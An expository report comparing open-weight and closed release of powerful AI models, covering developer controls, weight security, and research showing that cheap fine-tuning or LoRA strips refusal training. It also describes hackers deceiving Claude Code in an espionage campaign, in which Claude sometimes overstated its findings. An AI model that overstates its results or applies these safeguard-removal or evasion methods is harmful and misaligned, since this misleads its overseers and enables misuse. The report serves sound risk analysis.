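# Open-weight and closed release of powerful base models, and the risk-management duties of each

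## Base models, weights and the ways of releasing them

A large AI model, once trained, is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The developer can publish that file for anyone to download (open-weight release), or keep it and let people use the model only through the developer's own servers, using an app or a programming interface, or API (closed release). Whoever holds the weights can run, copy and change the model without asking anyone. A customer of a closed model can do only what the developer's software permits, and can lose access altogether. Much of the argument about managing the risks of powerful models stems from this difference, because it determines which precautions still work after release and who can take them.

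### How a developer makes a base model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training a network means showing it examples, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. A language model trains on text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment.

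The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, divides model development into stages. Developers first gather material from across the internet and remove duplicates and some of the harmful content. In pre-training, the main run, the network then processes billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even more modest runs are beyond the means of nearly everyone. The French company Mistral, for example, trained its Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen,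 2026).

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. It has not yet been trained to hold a conversation, follow instructions or refuse requests. It continues a request for a poison recipe as it would any other text, and if its training data included documents of that kind, it is likely to produce the recipe.

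Post-training is all the training that follows the main run. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and training strengthens the tendencies that led to the rewarded ones. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Post-training also includes refusal training, in which developers use the same methods to teach the model to turn down requests for, say, malicious software.

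Post-training gives current models much of their capability, as well as shaping their safety behavior. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's newest model as a version of Kimi K3 with far more computing power spent on post-training, across hundreds of kinds of task. On Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning between a public preview and the final release, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming, rose from 28% to 41%. Its refusal rate for malicious hacking requests rose from 95% to 97% over the same period. In Mistral's comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused only 51% of such requests, so a post-trained model's refusal rate seems to depend heavily on what its developer decided to train for.

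Nearly everyone who has used a chatbot has used a post-trained model, but a developer that publishes weights can release the raw base model, the post-trained model, or both. Post-training adds refusals that the raw base model lacks. These refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned, and further training can remove them.

Commercial products also add software around the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Filters that block harmful inputs or outputs are usually part of this added software, so someone who downloads a weights file doesn't get them unless the developer publishes them too.

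### What a weights file is and what it takes to run one

Weights cannot run on their own. The Open Source Initiative defines a working model as consisting of an architecture (the plan for how its units connect), parameters (most of which are weights), and inference code (the program that runs an input through the network to produce an output). Inference code for well-known architectures is easy to find, and two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, serve most open-weight models.

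Hardware is the harder part of running a large model. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter it needs 5.6 terabytes. Rounding each parameter to four bits cuts this to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality, but a good laptop has only a few dozen gigabytes of memory. Most of the largest models now use a design called mixture-of-experts, in which each step uses only part of the network, so they need less computation than their size suggests. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, under 4% of the total. But the active part changes from one word to the next, so the machine generally has to keep the whole model readily accessible.

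Memory requirements put the biggest open models in data centres or on rented cloud machines, though this is changing. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a model of 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, for use on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. Its weights would fill 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 408 gigabytes at four bits, so a desktop presumably runs a compressed version. The type of chip also matters. Amazon tuned its open-weight model Ergo for its own processors, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that it was unclear how easily outsiders could initially run it.

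*Beyond Release* (2025) separates release from access. Release is the developer's decision about which components to make available and to whom. Access is whether a given person can use them, which depends on the person's resources, how easy the components are to use, and whether they serve the person's purpose. The distinction matters for risk because a lone amateur with a laptop can do little with a terabyte-sized file on a public website, while a well-funded group can rent the hardware it lacks. Hardware requirements that keep people out this year may not do so for long.

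### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source", and for most of them the label is wrong. The Open Source Initiative, the body that keeps the standard definition of open-source software, settled a definition for AI in 2024. Users must be free to run the system for any purpose, to examine how it works, to modify it and to pass it on. InfoQ (2024) lists what a developer has to supply for that:

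- the parameters, on terms that allow modification;
- the complete code for processing the data and training the model;
- information about the training data, including its sources, selection, labelling and processing.

The last is the most demanding because it has to be detailed enough, as The Decoder reported, for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data. The definition does not require the raw data in every case, since developers cannot legally share some of it, but the Open Source Initiative does ask for all the training data they can share.

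The same conditions apply to a model's parts, so weights alone don't meet them, however permissive the licence. Weights resemble a compiled program shipped without its source code, but they are easier to modify than most such programs, since fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without any knowledge of the original data. Licences also vary considerably. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama models with restrictive conditions and without training code. There is still some disagreement about which components a developer must publish, and about whether a licence that forbids certain uses can count as open source.

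The distinction matters more for checking a model than for misusing it. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals needs little besides the weights. But an outside researcher can test published weights at length and still have no way of knowing what went into training them.

### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release, from secrecy to full publication, based on systems announced from 2018 to 2022. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights. The examples below are Solaiman's, except those for downloadable models, which come from Bengio and colleagues.

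| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; at the extreme they do not know the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Whatever the developer allows at each step, widening over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's own app or site | Midjourney |
| API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 |
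| Downloadable | Run, study and change their own copy | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | The same, with the training data and code as well | GPT-J |

Further down the table, outside audit and research get easier, and misuse gets harder to control. Solaiman also considers the concentration of power, which safety arguments tend to leave out. Closed release lets a few rich companies decide what the technology does and for whom, and this harm should be weighed against the harm that a careful gatekeeper prevents.

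The levels are not cleanly separated. Staged release is a timetable that a developer can apply to any kind of access. Bengio and colleagues rightly treat fine-tuning services as a separate level, with GPT-5 as the example. The customer supplies training examples, the developer adjusts a version of the model on its own servers, and the customer uses the result without holding the weights. This gives the customer some power to change the model, while the developer can still monitor what the customer does and refuse it. The definition of "fully open" is also disputed. Solaiman includes BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers, but Bengio and colleagues put it one level lower because its licence restricts some uses.

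Gating, where the developer vets each applicant, can apply to both hosted models and downloads. It works much better for hosted models, because a developer can cut off an account on its own servers but cannot stop an approved researcher from passing a file to a colleague. Weights can also leak before a planned release. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service first and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

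OpenAI had already caused the first big public dispute over withholding weights. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a raw base model, but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, citing uses such as mass-produced fake news. Over nine months it released four sizes, smallest first, while studying possible misuse internally and with outside partners. Critics thought the company was exaggerating the danger and keeping the model from the researchers best placed to check. Defenders replied that the field needed practice at withholding models before it built one that warranted it. That November OpenAI released the full model, which is tiny by present standards, with fewer than a thousandth of K3.1 Pro's parameters.

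Solaiman finds that openness was the trend until then, and that closed or limited release became more common afterwards. By 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters still tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. This could be explained by caution about stronger models or by the growing number of large companies able to build them and sell access, and the timeline can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI released no further open-weight language models until the two gpt-oss models in August 2025.

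### Who publishes weights in December 2026

Large models are no longer necessarily closed, and several developers now publish models with around a trillion parameters or more. The strongest models are still closed. When Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December, it compared eight open-weight models with five closed ones on 12 tests, and a closed model came top on 11. The exception was DeepSWE, a public programming test, on which the open-weight K3.1 Pro beat every closed model in the comparison. The margins varied widely. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6% and the best open-weight model scored 20.5%.

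K3.1 Pro had also come close in overall ability. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted on 23 October that the model scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ranked so high against the leading closed models. Newer closed models have since come out, and open-weight models usually lag closed ones by some months.

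Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, is the strongest American open-weight model so far. In Amazon's table it leads the open-weight models on four tests, three of them Amazon's own, and K3.1 Pro leads on the other eight. Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October. Franzen reported that its licence would be a custom one. In July the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch (*Inkling*, 2026).

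Few of these companies are consistently open or closed. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, but *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the company wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. A single model can also change category within weeks. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own services for about 12 days before releasing the weights, and Mistral allowed about three weeks for testing by developers, security specialists and government authorities. Thinking Machines Lab launched its next model on 5 November with closed weights, on a service where customers could already fine-tune it. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) scheduled the download of the weights for the following week, once outside safety testing was complete, and by 1 December Amazon was listing the model as open-weight.

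## What a developer can still control after each kind of release

With a closed model, every prompt arrives at the developer's servers and every answer leaves from them. The company can check both, record which account sent what, and refuse the next request. Publishing the weights ends that position for good. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that set open-weight models apart from closed ones:

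- Broader access. A developer can restrict who may download the weights, but such restrictions are hard to enforce, so in practice the public may be able to get them.
- Greater customisability. Users can fine-tune the model, compress it or cut parts out of it, while a closed developer permits only the changes its own service supports.
- Local adaptation and use. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to the developer.
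- No way to rescind access. The developer and the download site can stop new downloads, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on.
- No way to monitor or moderate use. By default the developer sees nothing of what people do with the model on their own computers or on rented ones.

The benefits and the risks have the same origin here. The hospital can keep its records private precisely because the developer cannot see them.

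### The controls one at a time

Filters on a closed service are usually separate models, called classifiers, that score text for signs of harmful use. Anthropic's safety policy web page (2026) describes a design from October 2024 in which one classifier checks the prompt and another scores the answer as the model produces it. Slower checks run after the customer has the answer. A model that needs little compute scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model. The company uses the findings to help update the fast classifiers.

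Some developers publish filters along with their weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the filters can still prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give other companies a safeguard to build into their products. Filters on closed services have limits too. In computer security especially, an attacker and a firm testing its own defences can send much the same request, and a filter that blocks one will tend to block the other.

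Knowing who the user is helps with that problem. Under Anthropic's design, partners whose work requires looser safeguards go through extra vetting of their trustworthiness and the benefits of their proposed use. With open weights, the developer has to vet users before they download the model, and this failed for Meta's first LLaMA model, which leaked in March 2023. Vetting can also fail on closed services. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor on the day the model's limited release began.

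Usage monitoring looks for patterns across many requests that a check of any single exchange would miss, and ties them to an account. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, that after open release the developer can no longer detect abuse or trace a particular case back to its source. Hosting companies that run open models for others can do some monitoring, but the developer is left with little more than download counts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, but that figure doesn't show how people used it. Closed developers' monitoring is also incomplete, because they can't see what a customer does with other companies' models, and even within their own service they may see only a small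 part of a larger project.

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. This limits the scale of misuse and slows distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on a closed model's answers. The American research organisation RAND (2024) lists distillation as one way to steal a model and a cap on queries per login as one defence. On a closed service, the limit has to leave room for heavy legitimate use, such as AI agents that write software all day. With public weights, the only limit is the user's hardware.

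The developer of a closed model can ban an account, which cuts off its access immediately. An open-weight developer has no accounts to ban and can only forbid certain uses in the licence, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Bans on closed services are limited too, because they come after at least some misuse and the banned person can switch to another company's model or an open-weight one.

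Developers can also change or withdraw the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluation then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues note that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that the developer of a harmful open-weight model stop downloads to slow its spread and publish a safer version to make the old one obsolete. But a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it, and someone misusing the old version has no reason to. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. Even with a closed model, though, a developer can act only on faults somebody has found, and the public already had the faulty version of GPT-4o by the time OpenAI withdrew it.

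Marking generated content is meant to help people who may never have used the model. A watermark is a pattern in the output that software can detect but people do not notice, and metadata is a label attached to the file. A closed service can add either to everything it produces, but someone running a model locally can leave them out. Developers can train a mark into the weights, though Tse and colleagues say that fine-tuning or editing can remove it. People can also strip marks from a closed model's output. The UK AI Security Institute still values marks for studying how AI-generated material spreads, which seems right so long as nobody treats a missing mark as proof that a person made something.

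| Control | On the developer's servers | Once weights are public | Weak point of a closed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Check each prompt and answer | Users can leave them out | Attack and defence can look alike |
| Identity checks | Tie access to a vetted customer | Possible only before download | Outsiders may obtain a customer's access |
| Usage monitoring | Finds patterns across requests | None by the developer; some by hosts | Covers only the developer's own models |
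| Rate limits | Cap the scale of misuse and copying | Hardware is the only cap | Must allow heavy legitimate use |
| Account bans | End an account's access immediately | No accounts, only licence terms | Follow the misuse; users can go elsewhere |
| Patching and withdrawal | Change the model for every customer | Old copies remain; updates are voluntary | Someone must find the fault first |
| Marking of content | Labels all output | Users can omit or remove marks | People can strip marks from output |

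### What a closed developer has to do

Server-side controls work only while somebody operates them, so a company that keeps its weights closed for safety reasons has to run the filters and checks, watch for misuse, and respond to it for as long as the service lasts. It also has to guard the weights, because a thief would have a copy of the model without any of these controls.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats misuse of the product and theft of the weights as two routes to the same harm. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that neither route makes individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also commits to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first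 set, continuing to pay outsiders who find flaws (a bug bounty), and gathering intelligence on people trying to get past its safeguards.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff build safeguards for a dangerous capability, test them with automated evaluations and simulated attacks, and then estimate the remaining risk. An internal governance body has to accept that estimate before Google releases the model to outside users. Google continues monitoring after release and can revise both the estimate and the safeguards in response to incidents.

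The law now requires some of this, but much of it still depends on companies' own written promises. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, properly independent audits and clear rules on who decides. These gaps are especially serious for closed release, because outsiders cannot inspect the controls and have to take the developer's word that they work.

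### An espionage campaign on a closed model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

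The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the internal network. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also made the final decisions about which data to take.

Keeping the weights closed did not prevent any of this. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful work, but the hackers lied about who they were and what the work was for. The sustained activity triggered detection, but only after the campaign was under way.

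Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and coordinated with the authorities. The company then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would have seen nothing, and discovery would have depended on the victims' defences.

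The case is weaker evidence on how much misuse monitoring catches, because the account comes from the developer, which can report only the campaigns it detects. The bans also did not end the group's ability to operate. Its software mostly tied together freely available security-testing programs, so the hackers could presumably have connected a different model, perhaps with worse results. Claude was itself unreliable, since it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work.

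Anthropic has continued to publish on misuse. The German research organisation Fraunhofer links the company's September 2026 report to 37 of the numbered threat groups in its catalogue.

### Protecting the weights from theft

Anthropic could cut off the hackers in the espionage case by banning their accounts, but it could not have done so if they had stolen the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version on a large scale. A secret theft may be worse than an open release in one respect, because the thief has the model while outside researchers and defenders do not.

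RAND argues for guarding the model's weights above other files because a thief who obtains them avoids the expense of training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and reproducing such a model would take comparable computing power, data and expertise. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might work it out from the weights. RAND noted that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered.

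Weights are easier to protect than ideas. The file is very large, and most employees who work with the model don't need to read all of it, whereas an engineer can leak a design from memory.

RAND identified 38 ways of getting at weights. They include exploiting out-of-date software, stealing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' equipment and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap: a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. After interviewing about 30 experts, RAND defined five security levels (SL) by the kind of attacker each should stop. The measures are cumulative:

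- SL1 stops amateurs. It requires ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login and a record of who opens sensitive files.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets. Weights stay on servers and off personal devices, and outside specialists test the defences.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and the company's own employees. Even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.
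- SL4 stops most routine operations by leading state hacking groups. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and there are four independent layers of security.
- SL5 should stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Except when serving users, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside, behind eight independent layers.

SL4 limits the speed of the connection out of the secure area, so a large model takes a long time to steal. At one megabyte a second, a 1.4-terabyte model takes about 16 days to leave, which gives defenders time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure highly effective and compatible with normal work, while others thought it useless and disruptive. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the top two levels. The most extreme views were that SL3 measures would be enough against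 anyone and that no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

Developers now use RAND's security levels as a common scale. Of the company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 11 cover weight security and nine contain capability thresholds. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but does not commit to the specific measures. It recommends SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals ("2+") for models that could severely increase the harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could replace any of its own AI research teams at similar cost.

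Google goes no higher than level 2+ for weapons because it thinks the groups with most to gain from a model's help are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. This overlooks that a more capable thief could steal the weights and then publish or sell them. Google also allows itself to depart from the recommended levels, for instance where comparable public models have weaker protection, or where it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

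Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly SL4 security for models that could help expert-backed teams develop novel weapons far deadlier than past pandemics, and for models that automate AI research. It does not promise to do so alone. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* attributes the change to Anthropic's argument that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a company that kept them alone might fall behind. The argument has some force for theft, because a thief can target the least protected company that has the desired capability, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

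*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 today, which would leave them exposed to capable states. Outsiders can't easily check that estimate because companies keep the details of their defences private. Anthropic has published an outline of its plans, under which staff need a colleague's approval and a stated reason for temporary access to the weights, and fake weights planted on the network help expose intruders.

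In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of the requirements, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It aims to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and activate it within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Under the draft, the weights stay in enclaves, each within a single building, where only approved and cryptographically signed programs can run. Any transfer too big for the enclave's narrow connection has to travel on encrypted physical media, which may rule out training one model across several sites. The surrounding network has no link to the internet, so the design suits models a company uses for its own research better than models it sells online.

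Guarding the file does not protect the know-how behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to training methods and design knowledge, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Some of these insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, and a rival with enough computing power could use them to train a strong model of its own.

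## How fine-tuning by third parties removes safeguards

Anyone who has a model's weights, whether downloaded or stolen, can continue training the model. Most do so for ordinary reasons. A law firm may want contracts in its house style, for example, or a ministry may want better answers in a language the developer neglected. But further training can also remove the refusals that the developer added in post-training, and removing them takes far less data and money than adding them did.

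### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning starts from a set of examples, each pairing a request with the answer the trainer would like. The software calculates how likely the model is to give that answer, adjusts the weights slightly to make it more likely, and moves on to further examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective like this:

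minimise over Δθ:  Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the model's existing weights and Δθ is the change training makes to them. Example i consists of a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions that an app's users don't normally see), a user's message uᵢ and the desired answer aᵢ. The term p is the probability that the changed model gives the desired answer to that prompt and message. The minus sign and the logarithm turn a low probability into a large penalty, about 6.9 for an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance and 0.7 for one with an even chance. Training therefore does most to raise the probability of the answers that the model was least likely to give.

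Fine-tuning works the same way whatever answers the training examples contain. A developer can train a model to refuse by using examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, and someone else can train it to stop refusing by using examples where the answers comply.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's three-part safety training for its Llama 2 chat models. Staff wrote hostile prompts and safe answers to them, and trained the model on the pairs. They then used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model for safety. Finally, they added a reminder to be safe and responsible before each prompt, and trained the model on its own answers with the reminder removed, so that it would learn to answer cautiously without one. All three methods change what the model tends to say, but none is designed to delete what it learned about chemistry or software during pre-training. Casper and colleagues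 point out that such knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it.

Undoing the training therefore takes much less work than doing it. The person removing the refusals only has to shift the balance between two responses the model can already produce, without teaching it any chemistry.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, and the computer must keep several extra numbers in memory for each weight it trains. For a large model, this takes a lot of expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that cost.

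A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to get its output, h = Wx. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so that h = Wx + BAx. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, so together they hold 262,144 numbers, 0.39% as many as W. The product of B and A is the same size as W, so it can change every entry, but only in fairly simple patterns. That restriction matters little if the desired change is simple, as a general shift from refusing to answering seems to be.

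Because the original weights W stay fixed, the trainer can store them in compressed form. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) puts the memory needed for a model of 70 billion parameters at 70 to 80 gigabytes with eight bits per parameter, and at least 35 gigabytes with four. The trained matrices A and B form a small file called an adapter, which other people can download and attach to their own copy of the model.

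### The first experiments

Qi and colleagues tested the open-weight, seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. They fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then tried 330 different harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. This is stricter than counting the requests a model fails to refuse, because an answer can be too vague or weak to earn the top score.

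Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with 50, and using 100 made no further difference. The ten-example run on Llama 2 took only five updates to the weights, whereas developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training. None of the test requests appeared in the training examples, so fine-tuning had largely removed the models' general tendency to refuse, rather than just teaching them specific forbidden answers.

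Two other studies from October 2023 focused on open-weight models. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that 100 examples and one hour on a graphics processor (GPU) were enough to subvert eight models from five organisations. The altered models still handled ordinary questions well. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 chat models of up to 70 billion parameters, with one GPU and a budget of under $200 that also covered generating the training examples.

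Lermen and colleagues found that the original 70-billion-parameter model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, while their altered version refused 0.6%. The altered version also complied with most requests to breach copyright, which the training examples did not cover. It scored one percentage point higher than the original on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense, a difference that is probably noise but rules out serious damage. Fine-tuning also removed more refusals than prompting did. In a separate test, the original models still refused 35 to 55% of the time after a simple prompt trick, while the altered 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions refused nothing.

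The price then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes on one GPU, for less than $2.50. By its estimate, this took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023. The savings came from better fine-tuning methods, which people develop for legitimate customisation and anyone can use.

### Larger and newer models

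Later measurements make it unlikely that the early results reflected a weakness of only small or immature models, at least up to a few hundred billion parameters.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and, separately, by editing the weights directly without training. Most of the original Llama models complied less than 5% of the time when asked about biological weapons, while the altered models complied up to 95% of the time.

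With or without safeguards, the models scored about the same on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to around 85% for the largest. Fine-tuning made the writing worse. Ratings of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in the larger models. An attacker can avoid this loss by editing the model directly, which caused no material drop in quality.

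Dombrowski and colleagues roughly estimate how much dangerous help a model gives by multiplying its knowledge score by its compliance rate. A model that scores 85% on knowledge and complies with 5% of requests gets 0.04, and at 95% compliance it would get 0.81. The gap between the original and altered versions grew with model size in both families, because larger models had more knowledge that refusals kept from users. A developer that tests only the version with refusals can therefore get similarly low figures for a small model and a very large one. The figure is only a proxy, since the knowledge questions are harmless in themselves and picking the right answer from four options is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work.

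A single failed attempt to remove a model's safeguards may only show that the researchers chose poor settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this common flaw by making 40 attempts with different settings for each combination of model and tampering method. It covers nine kinds of tampering and 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they were. The researchers counted an attempt only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test.

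Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack, including five given extra training to resist tampering. The limit on lost ability was important because, without it, the grader rated one version of Qwen3-8B as very harmful even though its score on the general test had dropped from 59% to 18%. Such a model would be little use to anyone planning an attack.

In smaller trials on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93. The eight-billion-parameter models from the same families had scored 0.81 and 0.83, so larger size gave no protection in this range.

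Evidence for models with a trillion or more parameters is thinner. Adam Hadley, director of the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism, reviews it in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point. Researchers have removed selected refusals from Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2, though at this scale the process is uncertain and often makes the model worse. Hadley's group also gave 27 models requests for help with terrorism. Overall, the models refused outright 57% of the time, but two copies that third parties had stripped of safeguards and posted on public sites complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

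*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses before releasing it. Hadley overlooks this in complaining that no major developer has published an attempt to remove its own model's safeguards before releasing the weights, but the complaint seems fair for most of the largest models now available.

Removing refusals also matters less where they were already weak. According to Hadley, British and American government testers found in July 2026 that the safeguards on Moonshot's own hosted version of Kimi K3 did not stop the model from trying to write code to exploit software flaws.

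### Losing safeguards by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on popular data sets with nothing harmful in them, and the harmfulness rate rose every time. The data sets were Alpaca and Dolly, which pair general instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train models to discuss images.

| Harmless training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
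|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

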